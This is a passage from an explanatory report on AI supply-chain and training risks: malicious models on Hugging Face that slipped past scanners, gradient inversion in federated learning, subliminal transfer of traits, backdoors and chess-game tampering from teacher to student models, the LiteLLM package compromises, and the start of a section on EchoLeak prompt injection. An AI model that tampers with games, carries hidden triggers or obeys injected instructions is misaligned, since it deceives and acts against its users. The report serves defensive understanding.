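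Scanners continued to miss malicious files after that. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a single 10-kilobyte pickle file, far too small to hold a language model's weights. It was online for three days and was downloaded 108 times, while every scanner on the hub either reported no issue or had not yet finished. Even a correct warning may not protect users. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found a model that the hub had marked as unsafe but still let anyone download.

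Hugging Face's antivirus scan also covers only files under 2 GB (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. Mir2k had also compressed the trojan in its other model, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

Isolated loading means opening a model on a separate or virtual machine with no real accounts, no valuable files and preferably no network connection. It works even against undiscovered flaws because nobody has to recognise the attack. However, JFrog's attacker targeted containers, the sealed-off environments in which companies often run models, because they frequently hold access keys. If the clinic's software company tested a model in a container that held the password to the patient records, the attacker could get the password and then the letters.

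Running a file in isolation first can also fail to expose malware. Mir2k's trojan and the fake Privacy Filter's password stealer both checked for signs of a virtual machine, so either might have done nothing harmful in one and attacked later on an ordinary computer.

Cornelißen recommends recording the exact version and hash of a model that someone has checked. This would have kept out Mir2k's later template, but not the trojan, which was in the file from the beginning. A hash shows only that a file has not changed, and a digital signature would add only who signed it.

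### What five in 3.27 million can show

Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, but that rate makes the hub look safer than the scan can establish. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Malspark also analysed 572,184 chat templates, so most repositories had no template it could check.

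Some attacks would leave both the template and the end of the file clean. GGUF files usually store rounded weights to save memory, and *Mind the Gap* showed that an attacker can train a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after rounding. The malicious behaviour is then in the weights, where Malspark's method cannot find it. Nobody knows whether the hub has any such models, or how many.

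Broader searches produce far larger numbers. The security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found thousands of suspicious repositories by examining configuration files. A suspicious file is not necessarily an attack, since an honest developer's old pickle file can also run code, so these totals probably overstate the number of attackers as much as Malspark's understates it. *Canary*, an unsigned audit closer in method to Malspark's, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, about six times Malspark's rate, though the two may have used different definitions or looked at different times.

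A scan on a single day also misses anything the hub has already removed, including the fake Privacy Filter and JFrog's 13 repositories, disabled two days earlier. Attackers also use parts of Hugging Face that a scan of model repositories does not cover. A few days later, JFrog found 3,501 demonstration pages that led visitors to malware disguised as game cheats, as TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports. Earlier in the year, another group stored Android malware in datasets and uploaded a new variant about every 15 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*.

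The download count is just as hard to interpret. The title of Düzgün's report puts the number of victims at more than 2,400, but Cornelißen objects that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, and that the number of infected computers is unknown. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that activated it. However, the total had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, when the hub had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one timdedid model was still available the next day on Ollama, another site for downloading models, with 173 downloads.

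Downloads are also very uneven, so the share of repositories that are malicious doesn't measure a particular user's risk. One Mir2k model accounted for 1,488 of the five malicious repositories' 2,428 downloads, and that total was about 2% of Llama 3.1 70B's downloads in a single month. Someone who gets a well-known model from its developer's official account is unlikely to download a malicious file like these. The risk is higher for people who want "uncensored" versions from unknown accounts, which all five repositories offered. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models, apparently to have them ready when people began searching for those models.

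## Algorithms: leaked inputs and inherited traits

A training procedure can leak data or pass on unwanted behaviour even if nobody has tampered with the files and the software has no bugs. When hospitals train a model together, the numbers they exchange can reveal patients' records, breaching privacy and confidentiality. A model trained on another model's harmless-looking output can pick up that model's harmful tendencies, which is a failure of integrity. Both weaknesses are intrinsic because they follow from the mathematics of training.

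### Sharing gradients instead of records

Suppose several hospitals want to train a model together but may not share patient records. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and sends a server only a gradient, which contains one number for each of the model's weights. Each number measures how fast the model's error on that participant's records would grow if the weight increased. The server averages the gradients, moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, and sends out the new weights for the next round.

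Gradients can reveal the hospital's records, though for a long time people believed they were safe to share. The records never leave the hospital, but the hospital calculates the gradient from them, and in the simplest case anyone who sees the gradient can recover a record by division.

A linear layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. With two inputs, its output is

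y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and let e be the rate at which L grows as y grows. Raising w₁ slightly raises y by x₁ times as much, while raising b raises y by the same amount. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w₁ = e × x₁  ∂L/∂w₂ = e × x₂  ∂L/∂b = e

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the input, unless the error is zero.

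For example, a model might predict the length of a hospital stay from a patient's age and number of earlier admissions. Its weights are 0.1 and 1, its bias is 0, and its loss is half the squared error, so e is the prediction minus the true answer. A hospital trains it on a woman of 70 with 3 earlier admissions who stayed 8 days. The model predicts 0.1 × 70 + 1 × 3 = 10 days, so e is 2. The hospital sends the server gradients of 140 and 6 for the weights and 2 for the bias. The server divides 140 and 6 by 2 to get her age, 70, and her number of earlier admissions, 3. Because it knows the weights, it can also recompute the prediction of 10 and subtract the error of 2 to learn that she stayed 8 days.

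This calculation fails when gradients are averaged over several records. Suppose the hospital adds a man of 40 with one earlier admission who stayed 6 days. The model predicts 5, so the error is −1 and his gradient is −40, −1 and −1. The averages for the two patients are 50, 2.5 and 0.5, and division now gives a 100-year-old with 5 earlier admissions, who matches neither patient. Many pairs of patients would fit these averages, because the server has three numbers for six unknowns (two ages, two admission counts and two errors).

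Real layers leak more about the patients than this example suggests, because they have many outputs, each with its own weights and bias. If an output has an error for only one record in the batch, division recovers that record exactly. Otherwise, the outputs mix the same records in different proportions, and together these mixtures narrow down what the records can be.

### From photographs to sentences

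Most networks have many layers, and division recovers only a layer's own input. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) described an attack on whole networks. The attacker invents a random record and label, calculates the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the real gradient. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the invented record to bring the two gradients closer, until they match. By then the invented record is usually a close copy of the real one.

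Zhu and colleagues recovered small images, including photographs of faces, almost pixel for pixel. With BERT, an early language model, they started from random words and, after 30 adjustments, recovered sentences from a conference website with only a few errors. The attack also worked on small batches of images, though larger batches took more adjustments. The conditions favoured the attacker because the team used untrained models and altered the image network to make its calculations smoother. A year later, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (*iDLG*, 2020) showed that the correct label can be read from the gradient with certainty in a common type of classifier.

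Later attacks recover text from larger language models. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes some of them as nearly perfect, provided the attacker sees a participant's gradient and knows the model's design and weights. The server in federated learning normally has all of these. Because text consists of tokens from a fixed list, an attack called DAGER can test which tokens fit the gradient. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this gives almost perfect results for small vocabularies but requires a slow brute-force search. The search takes more computation as batches grow, according to *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), and most other attacks work only with small batches. *SOMP* (2026) weakens the protection that large batches provide by separating texts whose gradients have been added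 together. Its improvement over earlier attacks was greatest when the texts were long and the batches large.

Recovering text from modern models is still difficult, but *TIGER* (2026) warns that this does not show the text is safe, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. There is even less evidence about the risk to participants who train only adapters (small add-on sets of weights), since most published attacks assume that participants train the whole model.

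### Hiding each gradient in a sum

A participant can add random noise to its gradient, as in differentially private training, but noise strong enough to stop the 2019 attack cut accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of image from 76.3% to 45.3%. Noise a tenth as strong lowered accuracy by only three percentage points but did not stop the attack. Setting the smallest numbers in the gradient to zero worked better, as long as more than about 20% of the gradient was zeroed.

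Secure aggregation keeps the gradients accurate but lets the server learn only their sum. Suppose the two patients above belong to different hospitals, whose gradients for the age weight are 140 and −40. The hospitals secretly agree on a random number, say 500. The first adds it and sends 640, and the second subtracts it and sends −540. The server cannot tell either hospital's gradient, but the sum is still 100. With more participants, every pair agrees on its own random numbers, one for each weight, and all of them cancel in the sum.

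This does not work with only two hospitals, because each can subtract its own gradient from the total to find the other's. With twenty, the server would need the help of nineteen to find the last one's gradient. The sum can also reveal a record if only one participant has a nonzero number at some position. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adds extra masks to individual numbers. With 256 participants and a tenth of the numbers masked again, users sent 1.21 times as much data as under an existing protocol. With 40% masked again, their computing time was up to 6.4 times as long.

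Basic masking adds almost no overhead for a small model. *SecFD-FL* (2026) used it to train a forecasting model with 46,860 weights among five participants. The ten pairs of participants exchanged 640 bytes of secrets once, and each participant then needed about 10 milliseconds per round to generate its masks. If that time grew in proportion to model size, generating masks for 8 billion weights would take half an hour per round.

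Overhead also depends on the number of participants, since twenty hospitals form 190 pairs. In a simulation with brain recordings and up to 70 participants, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) found that the overhead of basic secure aggregation rose substantially as participants joined. Guarding against participants who break the rules added further overhead because it required signatures and consistency checks. *DisAgg* (2026) reduces the work by having a small group of participants add up the updates. With more than 10,000 participants, it was at least three times as fast as the previous best protocol, though the updates in those tests contained only tens of thousands of numbers.

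Secure aggregation protects gradients on their way to the server, but the finished model can still memorise a patient's telephone number. Secure aggregation also hides individual gradients from the server, which makes it harder to detect a participant who sends poisoned ones.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A model can also acquire bad behaviour from training data in which nobody could find anything wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal. To rule out an effect of the numbers task itself, they also trained a control student on numbers from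 a teacher without the instruction.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The preference also passed to the student through computer code. In another experiment, the researchers made the teacher give harmful answers and removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student still gave harmful answers. Hughes used one of these answers as the headline of *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

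Others have since reproduced the effect in models that anyone can download. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The trained model named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% for the control. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested the effect with politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

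They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary numbers. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5, so a company would be unlikely to screen out such data by looking at how often each number occurs.

### Why a small step cannot lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the effect. A teacher and a student start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any set of inputs, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce that difference, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, as Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write it. (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.)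 To check whether the two movements agree, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = (JΔ) · (JΔ) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about.

A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows why. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and training has raised the teacher's first weight to 1. The student never sees an owl question and only matches the teacher's output on a numbers task. That output could depend on the weights in several ways:

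| Output on the numbers task | Teacher's output | Direction of the student's step | Student's liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight plus second | 1 | Both weights up | Rises |
| Second weight minus first | −1 | First up, second down | Rises |
| Second weight only | 0 | No step | Stays the same |

If the output is the second weight minus the first, a preference for owls lowers the teacher's output. The student can copy that drop only by moving its own weights in a direction that also increases its preference for owls.

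This no longer holds if the models were built differently. Suppose the teacher's output is the sum of its two weights and the student's is its second weight minus its first. To match the teacher's output of 1, the student has to raise its own, and it does so partly by lowering its first weight, which weakens its preference for owls. Between two models with billions of unrelated weights, pushes toward and away from the trait probably almost cancel, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

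The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights have changed only a little, and that the student takes a single small step to match the teacher's outputs. It does not rule out that the student's weights stay the same, and it does not cover the thousands of steps in real training.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added three meaningless outputs to the network, trained a teacher on digits, and trained a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, though it had never trained on one. Its training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but were almost at right angles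 to that direction. When the team removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, a student that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%.

Zhang and Chen found cases where the student inherited little or nothing of the teacher's trait. Transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from its starting point. They also made a teacher that recognised both digits and clothes confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student to match only its answers about digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. This resembles the last row of the table, where the output the student learns from does not depend on the relevant weight.

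### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, called a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's answers, and students did not pick up a liking for those animals. Different models represent the same animal differently, so a direction that helps predict one model's numbers helps little with another's.

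A single steering vector does not fully explain what a student model inherits from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they found reached only 48.8%.

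They also passed on behaviour that would worry a buyer more. One teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities reveal more than the teacher's text, but commercial services usually hide them.

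*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour transferred in a setting closer to commercial practice, where the students were agents trained on filtered records of a teacher's work. When the students could carry out their actions, unsafe behaviour was 20 percentage points more common than in a control group, but results varied widely between runs. A behaviour tied to a trigger did not transfer, though the teacher had not learned it well.

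### A real effect that often fails to appear

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small adapters and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at a certain adapter size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

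Later work gives reason to doubt that the effect is an "artifact", but not that it is fragile. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a follow-up by Feng found that the peak disappears with enough data and a learning rate suited to each adapter size. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that Feng also got transfer when training all the weights, but only with far more than the usual 10,000 examples. Its own tests with 10,000 examples produced no transfer under AdamW, a standard training method, and some under plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had found the reverse for adapters, where plain gradient descent failed to produce transfer. A company that sees no transfer with some training settings therefore can't assume that others are safe.

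The effect also varies by model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model, and the researchers do not know why. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite, including Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers.

Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's reduces the risk of inherited traits but doesn't remove it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families more easily through ordinary prose than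 through numbers.

### Choosing and checking a teacher

The theorem does not apply if the clinic's software company distilled the large model into a small one that started from its own weights. It could apply if the company made the small model by cutting down the large one. Developers often start a student from the teacher's weights this way to get better results. A company is more exposed if it uses one fine-tuned copy of an open model to generate training data for another copy. The second copy may inherit a backdoor or bias from the first, even if the data passed every filter.

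Reading the data more carefully would not help much. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased existing text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, but a company can't shuffle the words of a medical summary and still train on it.

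A developer can test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using its output, and record which model wrote which data. Such tests only find what the tester thinks to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a way to find a trait nobody suspected. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several unrelated datasets from one teacher. The skills needed for each dataset change the weights by different amounts, while the teacher's trait changes them in much the same way each time, so the most consistent change is probably the trait. Exaggerating that change made a model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always identifies some change, even if there is no trait, so a person has to judge the result. It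 has been tested only on animal preferences.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights, using a method that needs only one trained student. When they used students as the part of an image generator that reads the request, the teacher's favourite animal appeared more often in the pictures.

Both methods require access to the student's weights. The software company has them, but the clinic would have to ask its supplier which models generated the training data and whether anyone had tested them.

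## Algorithms: the compromise of the LiteLLM package

Outsiders can also attack the software that trains or runs a model. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that connects applications to AI models, and used them to steal passwords and access keys. One victim was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

LiteLLM lets a developer send requests to many companies' models in a single format. Some organisations run it as a gateway, a server through which all their applications reach the models. A gateway needs an access key for each model provider and can store them all in one database, so an attacker who gets into that database may find many keys. The package has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

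### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing keys

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks other software for vulnerabilities. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and took a privileged access key. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its keys, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

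On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4, and altered a component that other projects use to run Trivy automatically. Users select a release of this component by its version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code. Projects that requested the same version as before now received a program that stole their keys and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. Aqua Security says the attack was contained about three hours after it began, but lists the altered component as unsafe for nearly twelve hours. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

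The malicious code carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a known criminal group. Aqua Security notes that the label could be meant to mislead, but finds the group's involvement plausible because the methods resemble its earlier ones.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their build system, which automatically tests, scans and publishes each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give three reasons why this exposed the company they run: all the build steps shared one environment, the publishing keys were permanently stored there, and the system did not specify which version of Trivy to install. The malicious Trivy could therefore read the key for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python Package Index, where Python developers get most of their packages. TeamPCP's theft was an extrinsic threat, but the shared environment and the permanent keys were intrinsic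 flaws that LiteLLM could have fixed at any time.

### Two and a half hours on the package index

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The hidden code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. In 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started on the computer, even to run a program that did not use LiteLLM.

That change exposed the attack, because the hidden code started a new Python process, which ran the hidden code again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* calls this a mistake by the attackers. The runaway processes froze the computer of Callum McMahon at FutureSearch, who traced the problem to LiteLLM. McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to investigate. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison,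 2026) recounts that Claude confirmed the malicious code in a fresh download and suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

The attackers tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated accounts spammed the public discussion of the compromise, and someone used the LiteLLM owner's account to close the discussion as "not planned", according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

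PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the first warning came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and that PyPI quarantined the package, stopping further downloads, after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives only about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC, when the malicious versions were gone, to check their systems. It then paused releases, replaced its keys and hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system.

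### Why the source code looked clean

LiteLLM's developers write and review their source code on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The package on PyPI is a separate file that a build system normally creates from that source and uploads. With the stolen key, the attackers could upload their own file without changing anything on GitHub. Someone who read all the public source code would have found no sign of the attack, and people who installed LiteLLM from GitHub were safe.

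The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that GitHub had no release matching the two malicious versions, which was one warning sign. A more thorough check is to compare a package's contents with its supposed source. LiteLLM did this for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them all clean, but few users would do it before every installation.

Many users did not know they were installing LiteLLM. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026), McMahon was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor and never asked for LiteLLM. The installer fetched it automatically because the plugin depended on it. If the clinic's software company had updated its assistant that morning, any of the assistant's forty dependencies could have brought in LiteLLM the same way.

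The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so roughly 258,000 would be expected in the time before the quarantine. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations accepted whatever version was newest. Far fewer organisations were affected than there were downloads, because build systems often reinstall the same package for every test.

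### What the attackers collected

The hidden code searched for cloud access keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers and publish software. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and leave a backdoor. Some of the stolen keys could let the attackers publish malicious versions of other packages, just as keys stolen from Trivy's users had given them access to LiteLLM.

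In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) links 118,829 sets of files from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. A company's presence in the archive means that the attackers had some of its credentials, but doesn't prove that they used them to enter its systems. Removing the malicious package doesn't invalidate stolen credentials, and TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some still worked nearly five months after the theft.

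### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. In a notice on 25 June, after an investigation with Mandiant and other outside specialists, Mercor (2026) again named LiteLLM as the cause. This attribution rests on the company's own account, and the notice does not explain how the intruders got from stolen keys to Mercor's data.

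The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data, though researchers at the security company Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with the group. Samples on the Lapsus$ site appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

*Mercor Data Breach* (2026), by the law firm Hausfeld, cites a legal complaint with a more detailed breakdown. It lists 211 gigabytes of candidate records, about 3 terabytes of videos and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The complaint relies on public reporting, and its total roughly matches the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed, so it may only repeat the attackers' figures.

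| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by attackers, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, and none about employees | CVs, social security numbers, identity documents, interview recordings, facial data and screenshots |
| Customers' data | A "very limited" impact on customer information | Training datasets and details of secret AI projects |
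| Amount taken | No figure | Up to four terabytes, including source code |

Mercor's notice does not include the number of people affected, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000. This would be less than 1% of Mercor's experts, so "a very limited subset" could still mean tens of thousands. Mercor offered those affected identity protection and found no evidence that their data had been used for fraud.

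The AI developers worried more about their training methods. A data supplier may know which tasks a developer wants its next model to learn and how the developer judges the answers, and a competitor could use this information without seeing the model. According to LLMBase's *Meta pauses Mercor partnership after data breach exposes AI training secrets*, OpenAI confirmed that its users' data was unaffected and did not suspend its projects, but it was investigating how its training data might have been exposed. Anthropic also investigated. Mercor's final notice does not specify whether the customer information included training data or methods, so the theft of any developer's training secrets remains unconfirmed.

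Meta paused its work with Mercor, so contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor announced in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in the preceding months. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

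By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs also claim that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, passed the data to clients, and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. If true, these practices could have violated the contractors' privacy even without the theft. Mercor disputes the claims and says it follows the law.

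### Pinned versions and the container images

The simplest protection is pinning, which means specifying the exact version of a dependency instead of accepting the newest. Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 avoided the March attack. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package an application installs, including indirect dependencies, with a hash of each so that the installer can reject altered files.

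Pinning also protected LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from pinned dependencies, not the malicious PyPI packages, so customers who ran it were unaffected. Dholakia and Jaff's account shows, however, that the keys for publishing images were in the same environment as the PyPI key, so the attackers could probably have published malicious images too. LiteLLM's pinned dependencies would not have prevented this.

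The altered Trivy tags show that pinning only a version tag is weak protection, because whoever controls a project can point the tag at different code. GitHub even displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. Aqua Security now tells users to pin the full hash of the code instead.

### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM separated testing, scanning and publishing in its release process, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing keys. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved build system a short-lived credential for each release. A stolen credential of this kind soon expires, whereas LiteLLM's old key kept working after it was stolen. These changes address all but one of the causes that Dholakia and Jaff identified, and pinning Trivy addresses the last.

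But on 21 October the new release system itself "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. The company first blamed login credentials left in log files, but its full investigation found a different cause, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). In May somebody had accidentally published the master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental systems. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used it to extract a login credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then used the owner's access to steal two engineers' credentials.

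Previously, only an account tied to one laptop could approve releases, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish fixes for customers. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. The build system took its code from a copy of the project whose name differed from the original's by one hyphen, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The official source code was again clean, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* notes, but this time the malicious package carried LiteLLM's genuine signature.

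The several controls that the attacker defeated were less independent than LiteLLM initially said, because the owner's access helped the attacker get past all of them. Short-lived credentials gave no protection, since the attacker controlled the system entitled to request them. Requiring two people to approve a release works only if an attacker can't log in as both of them.

The October attack also compromised the container images. For about two and a half hours, anyone who requested the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious version. Users who had pinned an earlier version or used LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers were safe. About four and a half hours after the thefts, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

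The malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times in the 101 minutes before PyPI quarantined it. LiteLLM's downloads had by then reached about 23 million a week. Applying PyPI's method from March gives an estimate that about 21% of installations took the newest version, roughly half the earlier figure. More users may have started pinning versions or delaying updates, though the two download counts come from different sources and may not be fully comparable.

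Both attacks also depended on keys that somebody already knew were exposed. Trivy's team replaced only some of its keys on 1 March, and LiteLLM left one active from May to October. Cancelling every exposed key would have taken far less work than rebuilding a release system, and would probably have prevented both attacks.

### Waiting before an update

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI removed each within hours. Similarly, Aqua Security's commercial product adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a separate review, and the malicious version never reached it.

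A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that identifies urgent fixes and installs them immediately. A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware before the wait ends. McMahon found the March attack because he had just installed the newest version and a bug in the malware froze his machine. If everyone waited three days, finding malware would depend mostly on the researchers who scan new uploads to PyPI, and well-hidden malware could still be there when the wait ended.

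## Applications: assistants that confuse content with instructions

An attacker can use an email to make an AI assistant act against its user, even if every component of the assistant is genuine and up to date. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an employee one email, and Copilot would later disclose internal data without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it was only supposed to read.

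### How one email could get data out of Copilot

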